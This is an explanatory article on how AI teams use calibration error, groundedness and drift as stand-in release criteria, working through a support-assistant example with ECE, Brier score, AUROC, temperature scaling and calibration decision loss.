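# Calibration error, groundedness and drift as release criteria for AI systems

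## Why AI systems are released on stand-in measures

A release criterion is a condition that a new or changed AI system has to meet before its operators release it to users. The obvious criterion is that the system does its job better than the version it replaces, so that more customers get their problems solved or fewer patients come to harm. Teams can seldom use this criterion because measuring those outcomes takes too long or costs too much. Instead, they base the decision on technical measures that they can compute within hours or days, such as calibration error, groundedness and drift. Calibration error compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right, groundedness compares its statements with the documents it worked from, and drift compares present data with past data.

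The outcome of a deployment is the result it is meant to produce or avoid, measured on real users, such as a resolved case or an injury. A proxy is a quicker or cheaper measure used in place of the outcome. Improving any proxy can leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse.

### One change to a support assistant

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on a large language model, a program trained to produce text. When a customer writes in, the assistant looks up passages in the company's documents, writes an answer from them and attaches a confidence, the probability it gives to the answer being correct. If the confidence is high enough, the answer goes to the customer; otherwise, a human agent takes over. The outcome is whether the case is resolved with no repeat contact within seven days. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) uses almost the same assistant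 but counts a case as resolved only if no human had to step in.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the digital bank Nubank that transfer a conversation to a human when they detect low confidence in a reply, cannot fetch the data they need, or meet a situation outside their routines. At some of the companies covered in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a second model scores the confidence of each response, and experts read the low-confidence responses along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

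A vendor then releases a newer model, and an engineer proposes switching to it. The change could affect every answer the assistant gives, and instructions written for the old model may not suit the new one. The team therefore starts with an offline evaluation, which scores the new version on stored or simulated cases without exposing users to it. A few thousand past conversations are too many for staff to read, so a judge, which is a model that scores another model's output, does most of the scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines such a test for a refund request. The judge checks, among other things, that the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up, while ordinary code checks that the refund went through.

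The scores then have to become a decision. A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns measured values into one of three decisions: go on, stop, or gather more evidence. A threshold is the value of a measure at which the gate changes its decision. The company might settle on going ahead if the documents support at least 97% of the assistant's claims, stopping if they support fewer than 94%, and having staff read another 300 answers if the figure falls in between. (These numbers are invented, and choosing good ones is a problem in its own right.)

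If the new model passes, the team releases it in stages, each defined by how many users it reaches and how closely humans check the output. Nubank starts new versions at 1–5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, errors and transfers to humans. The company in the example could begin with 1% of customers and a human approving every reply, then move to 5% with spot checks. Eventually it runs an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version. This test gives the company its first fair comparison of the outcome, but it has already exposed its first customers on the basis of proxies alone. Makers of general-purpose chatbots follow a similar sequence, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness.

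Many proposed changes never reach an A/B test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe the constraints from inside Meta. Each experiment uses traffic, needs seven days for its readout and competes for a limited number of slots. A typical experiment decides between only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare, so the teams have to choose among the rest on other grounds.

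### Why the outcome is hard to use

The delay is longer than the seven days in the definition. If the company enrols customers in its A/B test for two weeks, it has to wait another week to see whether the last of them come back, so the full result takes three weeks. During that time the vendor may update the model again, or the company may rewrite half its help pages.

Many outcomes also take longer than seven days to measure. Retention and revenue may take 30, 60 or 90 days to mature, according to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), and a team that reviews its experiment early has complete results only for the customers who joined first. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of experimenters from 15 online platforms and four universities. They all agreed that platforms care most about results they track by the quarter or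 the year, and that nobody can run ordinary experiments long enough to see those results. Coding assistants are an exception, since a team can quickly check whether a program compiles and passes its tests. In contrast, *Measuring Agents in Production* describes an AI agent that handles insurance, whose operators learn of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

Serious harm is a different problem, because a small test will probably contain none of it. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations a week, and its assistant makes a very expensive mistake, such as promising a large refund that the company has to honour, once in 20,000 conversations. A 1% stage covers 1,000 conversations a week, so the team would wait 20 weeks on average for the first such mistake. If a new model doubled the rate, the average wait would still be ten weeks, and a month would most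 likely pass without a mistake under either model. Yet these cases matter most to a bank. As Gupta and colleagues note, one mishandled action there can cause a significant loss, and one bad conversation can drive a customer away.

It is also hard to find out what happened. The company's logs record whether a customer wrote again within seven days but not whether the problem was solved, so a customer who gave up looks the same as one who was satisfied. Surveys are of limited help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops at the US standards agency NIST, where participants expected that most people would ignore a pop-up survey and that the unhappy ones would answer it.

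The remaining option is to have people read and grade the outputs. Nubank had three operations analysts label each sample conversation and write down their reasons, then used the majority verdict. Anthropic treats human grading as the gold standard but lists it as expensive, slow and often dependent on experts. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams in regulated fields, where no public data exist, that spent months collecting and labelling cases. Hospitals have to link each prediction to what later happened to the patient. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, warns that most health systems have neither the staff nor the money to do this comprehensively.

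Even a team with time and money can misread the outcome, most likely because of hand-offs. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 800 are easy and 200 hard. The old model keeps all of them and resolves 90% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, or 82% overall. The new model's answers are no better, but it is less confident and passes every hard case to human agents, who resolve 80% of them. The resolution rate is now 90% among the cases the assistant kept and 88% among all cases, including those humans closed. By Schultzberg's stricter definition, where a hand-off counts as a failure, it has dropped to 72%. Whether the change counts as a success therefore depends on how the company treats hand-offs. Gupta and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a team can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to humans.

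A change in the mix of customers can also distort the comparison. If the company switches models on the first of December and compares December with November, it may find more resolved cases only because the holidays bring many easy questions about parcels. An A/B test removes this problem, since both versions serve December's customers, but it doesn't remove the hand-off problem, because handing cases over is part of what the new version does. The company has to decide how to treat handed-off cases when it defines the outcome. If it counts all cases regardless of who closed them, it should report the hand-off rate next to the result.

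Offline evaluation uses stored conversations from customers who were talking to the old model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines what happens when users change their requests in response to a new model. In that case, the ranking of two models on a fixed set of cases may not match their ranking in a live test. For example, customers who discover that the assistant can now resolve billing disputes will start bringing it billing disputes, but the stored cases may contain very few.

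### What each measure is supposed to foreshadow

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.9 are right. Calibration error measures the gap between the two and is meant to predict wrong answers that people act on. The assistant's confidence determines which cases a human sees. If the new model attaches 0.95 to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the wrong ones go straight to customers, who may cancel a contract or miss a deadline because of them.

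Groundedness, which many tools call faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the supplied sources support. It is meant to predict invented policy, such as a plausible refund period that appears nowhere in the company's documents. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), assessors checked the facts stated in a deployed support agent's answers, such as bonus amounts, deadlines and eligibility conditions, against the passages and records available to the agent. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) gives a judge a similar task, using a list of faults that includes fabricated rules, processes and timelines.

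Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It is supposed to be an early sign that an assistant will resolve fewer cases each month, even though it passed every check at release and nobody has changed it. For example, the company might launch a product that the documents barely mention, or cut its return period from 30 days to 14, so that the old answer to the same customer question is now wrong.

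A team can estimate a particular version's calibration error and groundedness before any customer sees it. Measuring drift requires data from two points in time, so it mostly helps a team decide whether to keep a released version in service. Drift also matters before release, because if the stored cases are a year old, good offline scores may reflect customers who no longer write in. Teams that monitor drift still need to monitor outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) limits its own methods to data and models, but advises hospitals to track treatment patterns and patient outcomes as well.

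### An accurate measure and a predictive one

Suppose the team reports that it has "validated" its groundedness score. This could mean that human readers who check the same answers against the same documents find about the same share of supported claims, which would make the score accurate. It could also mean that the share of resolved cases tends to rise when a change to the assistant raises groundedness, which would make the score predictive. People often confuse the two and treat good evidence that a score is accurate as evidence that it is predictive.

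A release decision needs a score that predicts how a change to the product will affect users. Schultzberg observes that validation usually tests whether a judge agrees with humans about individual outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks different models as people would. Neither test examines how a product change affected users. Drug researchers have long distinguished agreement from prediction in their work on surrogate endpoints, such as a blood marker that stands in for survival.

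An accurate groundedness score could still fail to predict how many cases get resolved. Suppose the new model quotes the documents nearly word for word and keeps to what they cover directly. Groundedness rises from 93% to 98%, and any human checker would confirm the figure. But a customer whose situation is slightly unusual receives a correct paragraph about someone else's situation and writes again three days later, so the team doesn't see the increase in resolved cases it expected from the higher score.

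IHI describes a hospital case with the same structure. A model predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, and it passed the standard test of how well it ranked patients by risk. When the oversight committee asked how often patients flagged as high-risk actually returned, it found that most did not. The ranking score was correct, but nurses who get ten alerts a week, of which only one or two are right, soon stop reading them, so the alerts don't prevent readmissions.

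An inaccurate score can still be useful for comparing versions of a model. If a judge misses a third of unsupported claims, whichever version wrote them, it overstates every version's groundedness, but a version that makes fewer of them will still score better. This works only if the judge's error rate stays the same across versions. If the judge misses more unsupported claims written in the new version's style, the score may rise even though groundedness hasn't improved.

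Showing that a score is predictive also takes much more work than showing that it is accurate. To show accuracy, the team needs only a sample of answers and some people to label them. Showing prediction requires a record of how both the score and the outcome moved after each of many past changes, with the outcome measured in live experiments. One earlier model swap that raised both could be luck. The past changes also have to resemble the new one, since a score that tracked resolved cases across small edits to the assistant's instructions may not do so when the whole model changes. Li and colleagues insist that the link between an offline proxy and live results be "measured rather than assumed". A company that has never run an A/B test on its assistant has not measured that link, even if its judge agrees closely with human readers.

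## Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration error, a team needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each test answer and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. Vendors seldom publish their models' calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. A company that wants to switch its support assistant to a new model will probably have to measure the model's calibration error itself.

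Checking whether an answer is correct is easy for multiple-choice questions or code with tests. For free-text answers, a grader has to decide what counts as correct, and grading mistakes can look like miscalibration. If an assistant is perfectly calibrated at confidence 0.95 but the grader wrongly fails one correct answer in 20, the assistant will appear to be right only about 90% of the time.

### Where the confidence comes from

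A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low values, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88. Both numbers apply only to a particular wording. If the model could equally well write "30 days" or "one month", the two phrasings share the probability, although they mean much the same to a customer. Many commercial vendors also don't give customers access to token probabilities.

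A simpler method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage is itself generated text.

The team can also put the same question to the model several times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. This takes several times as many model calls, and the share tends to be too high. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer "30 days" or "14 days", one answer usually leads by chance in ten samples, and its share averages 62%, although the model gives each answer only half the time. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) analyses this effect. Measuring the leading answer's share in a fresh batch of samples removes the upward bias, but the result can be too low, because the less common answer sometimes leads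 in the first batch.

### The formula and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, the team sorts its N test answers into M bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

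Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are correct, and conf_m their average confidence. Say the support assistant answers 1,000 test questions and uses only three confidence values:

| Answers | Confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

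The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. The assistant got 440, 210 and 100 answers right in the three bands, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

The formula uses absolute gaps, so the ECE does not show their direction. This assistant is overconfident in the top two bands and underconfident in the lowest. Its average confidence is 0.79, which is 0.04 above its accuracy, and a team can report this signed difference next to the ECE. A reliability diagram shows the direction in each band by plotting accuracy against confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

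### Discrimination and the Brier score

A second assistant could give the same 1,000 answers but attach a confidence of 0.75 to every one. Because 75% of the answers are right, its ECE is zero. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a predictor like this, which always reports the average, to show that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The company couldn't use the second assistant's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a human, because it is the same for every case.

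The second assistant lacks discrimination, meaning its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The three-band assistant scores 0.71 and the constant one 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect miscalibration, and a team has to report both AUROC and calibration error.

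The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it really believes. When all the answers in a band share one confidence value, the score splits exactly into three parts:

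$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathrm{calibration} - \mathrm{resolution} + \mathrm{uncertainty}$$

The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the bands. Resolution is the average squared distance between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is larger when a system sorts answers into better and worse groups. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and here is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The Brier score is 0.0037 − 0.0217 + 0.1875 = 0.1695 for the three-band assistant and 0 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.1875 for the constant assistant. A lower score is better, so the three-band assistant ranks first even though its ECE is worse.

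The calibration part, 0.0037, is tiny next to the total, so a team that watches only the Brier score could easily overlook an ECE of 0.06. Gopalan and Hu point out that squared error also doesn't distinguish unpredictable cases from cases that are predictable but too complex for the model, since either can produce a high score.

### How well calibrated the three sources are

Models' stated confidence is usually too high, and the excess depends heavily on difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, almost all the models were underconfident. Another task was to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was close. In the hardest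 version, where close meant within one year, stated confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so good calibration on easy questions is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent ones differ widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six companies' flagship models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and was right 83% of the time. On the answers to which it gave a confidence of 90 or more, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5 and was right 95% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, those figures for Fable 5 were 93.5 and 89%. The sample is small. The automatic grader also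 marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the real overconfidence is probably somewhat lower.

A newer model is not necessarily better calibrated than the one it replaces. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by far at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

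The evidence on token probabilities is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier work that found models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but less so after the later training that turns them into assistants. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that screen content for harm, the ECE of token probabilities ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and every model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities.

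Such comparisons may depend on how researchers measure token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set they tested, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probabilities had the lower ECE.

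Agreement among samples works well for some models, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that models without assistant training are remarkably well calibrated by this method. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares sample agreement and stated confidence for two model families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.95, while agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of less than 0.8. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all the extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Combining the two signals gave no reliable gain, but a test on 100 easy questions with so few errors could easily miss a real one. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the combination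 separated right from wrong answers better than either signal alone.

None of the three sources is best everywhere, so the company has to test the one it plans to use, with the exact prompt it will use. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. In the support assistant, each crossing would change whether a human sees the case.

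### Bins and small samples

Binning was easy in the three-band example because the assistant used only three confidence values. When confidences vary continuously, the ECE depends on where the team draws the bins. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold 100 answers at 0.81, of which 91% are right, and 100 at 0.89, of which 79% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. If the team splits the bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy.

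But narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so positive and negative ones add up instead of cancelling, which biases the estimate upwards. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie near 0.8, and 100 of its answers are sorted into ten bins of ten. The accuracy in each bin typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.10, so the measured ECE is about 0.10, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 answers, each bin holds 1,000 and the measured ECE is about 0.01. A team that tested its old model on 10,000 answers and its new one on 100 could therefore see a tenfold increase in ECE with no change in calibration.

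Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, this bias is at most the number of bins divided by the number of answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) sets the number of bins from the data, using the largest number for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

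The team can use simulation to find a baseline ECE for any choice of bins. It keeps the confidences from its test, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its stated confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows what a perfectly calibrated system would score on a test of that size. For the three-band assistant, the average is about 0.015, so sampling noise doesn't explain its ECE of 0.06.

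### Two measures proposed in 2026

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, doesn't require choosing bins. The team sorts the answers by confidence and computes y − c for each, so a correct answer at 0.95 gives 0.05 and a wrong one gives −0.95. It then multiplies each answer's value by its neighbour's, adds up the products and divides by the number of answers. If the model is calibrated, the values average zero around every confidence level, and so do the products. If answers near 0.95 are right only 88% of the time, the products there average 0.07 squared, or 0.0049, which is the squared calibration gap. Chance errors in separate answers are independent, so they tend to cancel when the products are averaged.

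On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is much lower only if calibration fluctuates rapidly between nearby confidence levels. In tests on models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews, it came closer to the reference value than the binned estimates did. The basic version assumes that no two confidences are equal, which is rarely true of stated percentages, but the paper includes an extension for ties.

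Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, say that a good measure should be actionable and testable. A measure is actionable if a low value limits how much people lose by treating the confidences as real probabilities, and testable if a modest sample gives an accurate estimate of it. They prove that no measure can have both properties if people act on the exact confidence. When every answer has a slightly different confidence, each value occurs only once, and a single right or wrong answer reveals almost nothing about a probability. They solve this by letting people round the confidence before acting on it.

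SCDL rounds each confidence at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, keeping its average unchanged. For every possible cutoff, it finds the groups of answers whose confidence and accuracy fall on opposite sides, and adds up how far their accuracy lies beyond the cutoff, ignoring differences smaller than a grid step. It then takes the cutoff with the largest total, and chooses the grid so that neither this total nor the grid step is large. In the three-band example, a cutoff of 0.90 would count the top band, whose confidence is 0.95 and accuracy 0.88, while a cutoff of 0.80 would count none. To cut the sampling error to a tenth, SCDL needs roughly 100 times as much data, while binned ECE used in the same way needs roughly 1,000 times as much.

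SCDL also avoids the sudden jumps of ECE. If a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half the answers are right, its ECE is zero. If it then raises its confidence to 0.501 for the right answers and lowers it to 0.499 for the wrong ones, the exact ECE jumps to about 0.5, although nobody would act differently on the new numbers.

### Errors that cancel when tasks are pooled

A low ECE over a mixed set of questions can hide large errors on each kind of question. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested it on 31 benchmarks by asking whether other models' outputs showed failures such as flattery or deception. Its ECE was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Small samples explain part of the difference,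 since even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074. However, on 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was above the range that chance would normally produce.

Jev's ranking within benchmarks was good, with a median AUROC of about 0.9, but its average probability typically differed from a benchmark's actual failure rate by 0.125. Pooling the benchmarks largely cancelled these errors because the average was too high in some and too low in others.

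A support assistant could give every answer a confidence of 0.8 but be right on 90% of parcel questions and only 70% of billing questions. With equal numbers of each, its pooled ECE would be zero, even though 30% of its billing answers would be wrong, rather than the 20% its confidence implies.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a milder case. A similar decision model had an ECE of 0.073 when all 1,065 items were pooled and 0.143 when each question type counted equally. One type supplied 681 of the items and dominated the pooled figure. In *Safety-Flag*, a Llama model had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful content and 0.730 on harmless content, much of which it wrongly flagged.

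A company should compute calibration separately for the topics it can recognise in incoming questions, and report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each. It can't, for example, group incoming content by whether it is harmful, because the model has to determine that. Unexpected groups are harder to find. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) proposes learning them from the model's internal representation of the inputs. Every extra split leaves fewer answers per group, so each group needs its own simulated baseline.

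### What recalibration can repair

If confidence is wrong in a consistent way, the team can correct it without changing the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes as dividing the score behind each probability by a constant τ. For a stated confidence c, the score is the log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)). After dividing, the team converts the result back into a probability. A τ above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5. The team chooses the τ that gives the lowest error on a set of graded answers.

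With τ = 1.5, the three-band assistant's confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45 become 0.877, 0.675 and 0.467. Its ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.016, about what a perfectly calibrated system would show on 1,000 answers. The team chose τ to fit these answers, so it would have to confirm the result on fresh ones. The answers and their ranking by confidence don't change, so accuracy stays at 75% and AUROC at 0.71. Even a perfect correction of all three bands would remove only the calibration part of the Brier score, leaving 0.1658.

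Recalibration therefore helps most when the ranking is already good. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but consistently too high to read as a probability. GPT-5.6-sol's answers in Sánchez's test are a harder case because all of its confidences on the clean documents lay between 90 and 100. If they vary little within that range, recalibration would assign about 0.83 to nearly every answer. The ECE would be close to zero, but the company still wouldn't know which answers to check. Correcting the agreement score also wouldn't identify errors that all of a model's samples repeat, because any correction treats them the same as unanimous correct answers.

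A single correction also can't repair errors that run in opposite directions. No value of τ can both raise the assistant's 0.8 for parcels and lower its 0.8 for billing. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence was much too high at some steps of a task and much too low at others. A single correction curve fitted to all steps cut the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028. This looked nearly perfect, but the opposite errors remained and cancelled out in the pooled figure. Separate corrections for each topic or step can fix this, but they need graded answers from each. Guo and colleagues tried to adjust Jev to each benchmark's failure rate without labels, and its decisions got worse.

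Some researchers instead retrain the model to state better confidences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests one such method and also measures its effect on a score that averages the stated confidence over agreeing samples. That score's ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the kinds of question used in training and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds, so the error on unfamiliar questions after training was as large as the error on familiar ones before it. A correction fitted to the old support assistant may transfer just as imperfectly to the new model, so the company should fit and test it again on the new model's answers.

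## When calibration error predicts good decisions

A company that makes calibration error a release criterion assumes that better-calibrated confidence leads to better decisions. For decisions that follow a fixed rule, a mathematical argument supports this assumption. Gopalan and Hu illustrate it with a rain forecast. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever it was at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the same rule is still the best, because it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, and likewise for every other value. The person's average loss also matches the loss they would expect from the forecast.

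Someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can't do better than treat it as the true probability, whatever the decision and the possible losses. Conversely, if treating a forecast as the true probability is the best policy for every decision, the forecast must be calibrated.

### The cost of an error depends on where it falls

Suppose a wrong answer from the support assistant costs the company 10, and handing a case to a human costs 1. An answer with confidence c has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − c), which is below 1 when c is above 0.9. The assistant should therefore answer on its own when its confidence is above 0.9 and hand all other cases to a human.

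The three-band assistant gives 500 answers with confidence 0.95, 300 with 0.75 and 200 with 0.45. Under this rule, it sends the 500 answers in the top band straight to customers. The company expects each to cost 0.5. But only 88% are right, so they cost an average of 1.2 each, 0.2 more than a human would have cost, and the company loses 100 over the 500 answers.

The calibration errors in the other two bands don't change who handles the cases. The middle band is right 70% of the time and the lowest band 50%, so those cases should go to a human whether the company goes by their confidence or their accuracy.

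The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its cost. If the top band had a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.95, its gap would shrink from 0.07 to 0.03, but the company would still lose 100. If the middle band were right only 40% of the time, its gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.35 at no cost. An error matters only when the threshold lies between the confidence and the accuracy, and the threshold depends on the company's costs:

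| Cost of a human | Answer alone above | Band with wrong decisions | Extra cost over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Top | 100 |
| 2 | 0.80 | None | 0 |
| 2.7 | 0.73 | Middle | 90 |
| 5.3 | 0.47 | Lowest | 60 |

The ECE is 0.06 in every row.

Miscalibration can also make a budget wrong without causing any wrong decisions. When a human costs 2, the rule makes the right decision in every band, but the company expects a total cost of 1,250 and pays 1,600. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes a measure for this kind of error, called utility calibration. It compares the payoff a user expects with the payoff the user gets, and reports the worst mismatch over any range of expected payoffs. It is meant to let users recognise when to expect a poor result, not to guarantee the best decision.

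### Calibration decision loss

A vendor that sells one model to thousands of companies can't know all their costs. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure for this situation, calibration decision loss (CDL), which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. For a single decision task, the loss is the average payoff that people give up by taking the confidence at face value instead of using it in the best possible way. CDL is the largest such loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

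$$\mathrm{CDL} = \sup_{u}\left(\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u(\sigma(c),y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u(\sigma_u(c),y)\right]\right)$$

Here c is the confidence, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and u gives the payoff of each action for each result. σ is any rule that maps confidence to an action, and σ_u is the rule that maps c to the action that would be best if c were the true probability.

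CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. For an ECE of 0.06, it lies between 0.0036 and 0.12. The range is wide because calibration error may move all of a system's confidences across a single decision threshold, or almost none of them. Suppose every answer has a confidence just under 0.5, but 56% are right. A user who rejects any answer that is more likely wrong than right rejects them all, and so decides correctly 44% of the time instead of 56%, a loss of 0.12. Now suppose the confidences are spread evenly and each is 0.06 too high. At any threshold, the error then changes the decision on only about 6% of the answers, and the CDL is about 0.004.

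The three-band assistant has a CDL of about 0.037, which comes from a task with a threshold just below 0.95. The company's rule, with a threshold of 0.9, loses 0.1 per case. On a scale where a wrong answer loses 1, that is 0.01, about a quarter of the worst-case loss of 0.037.

A test set can't give a reliable CDL when every answer has a slightly different confidence, which is why Bairaktari and colleagues round the confidences in SCDL. In their example, a perfectly calibrated system has confidences spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Its true CDL is zero, but the CDL computed from a sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample.

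A company that knows its costs needs neither measure, because it can grade a sample of answers on each side of its threshold and add up what the wrong decisions cost. According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI tools for antibiotic resistance, hospitals can likewise use an uncalibrated model that ranks patients well, provided that outside data show how it performs at one fixed cut-off. But they can't choose the cut-off by assuming that a predicted 0.3 means a 30% risk.

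### Informative but miscalibrated predictors

CDL compares a system with a corrected version of itself, whereas a release decision usually compares two different systems, and the better calibrated one may be less useful. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 100% on 99% of the rainy days and 0% on 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days its forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, because it rains on 51% of the days when it forecasts 49% and on 49% of the days when it forecasts 51%.

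This second forecaster is miscalibrated, yet nobody does worse by following it, whatever their costs. Its errors change a decision only when the threshold lies between 49% and 51%. Even then, they affect one day in a hundred and do little harm, while the other 99 days bring a large gain.

Being informative doesn't always make up for miscalibration, however. The constant assistant gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and has an ECE of zero. When handing a case to a human costs 1, it hands over all 1,000 cases, at a total cost of 1,000. The three-band assistant costs 1,100, because it keeps 500 answers that it should have handed over. When handing over a case costs 2, the constant assistant costs 2,000 and the three-band assistant costs 1,600. A gate that selected the assistant with the lower ECE would choose the constant assistant both times, which is the right choice only when handing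 over a case costs 1.

Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap as the largest payoff advantage that one system has over another across all decision problems of a standard size. The measure applies even when both systems are miscalibrated. A single company that knows its costs can more simply run the old and new models through the hand-off rule on the same graded cases and compare the totals.

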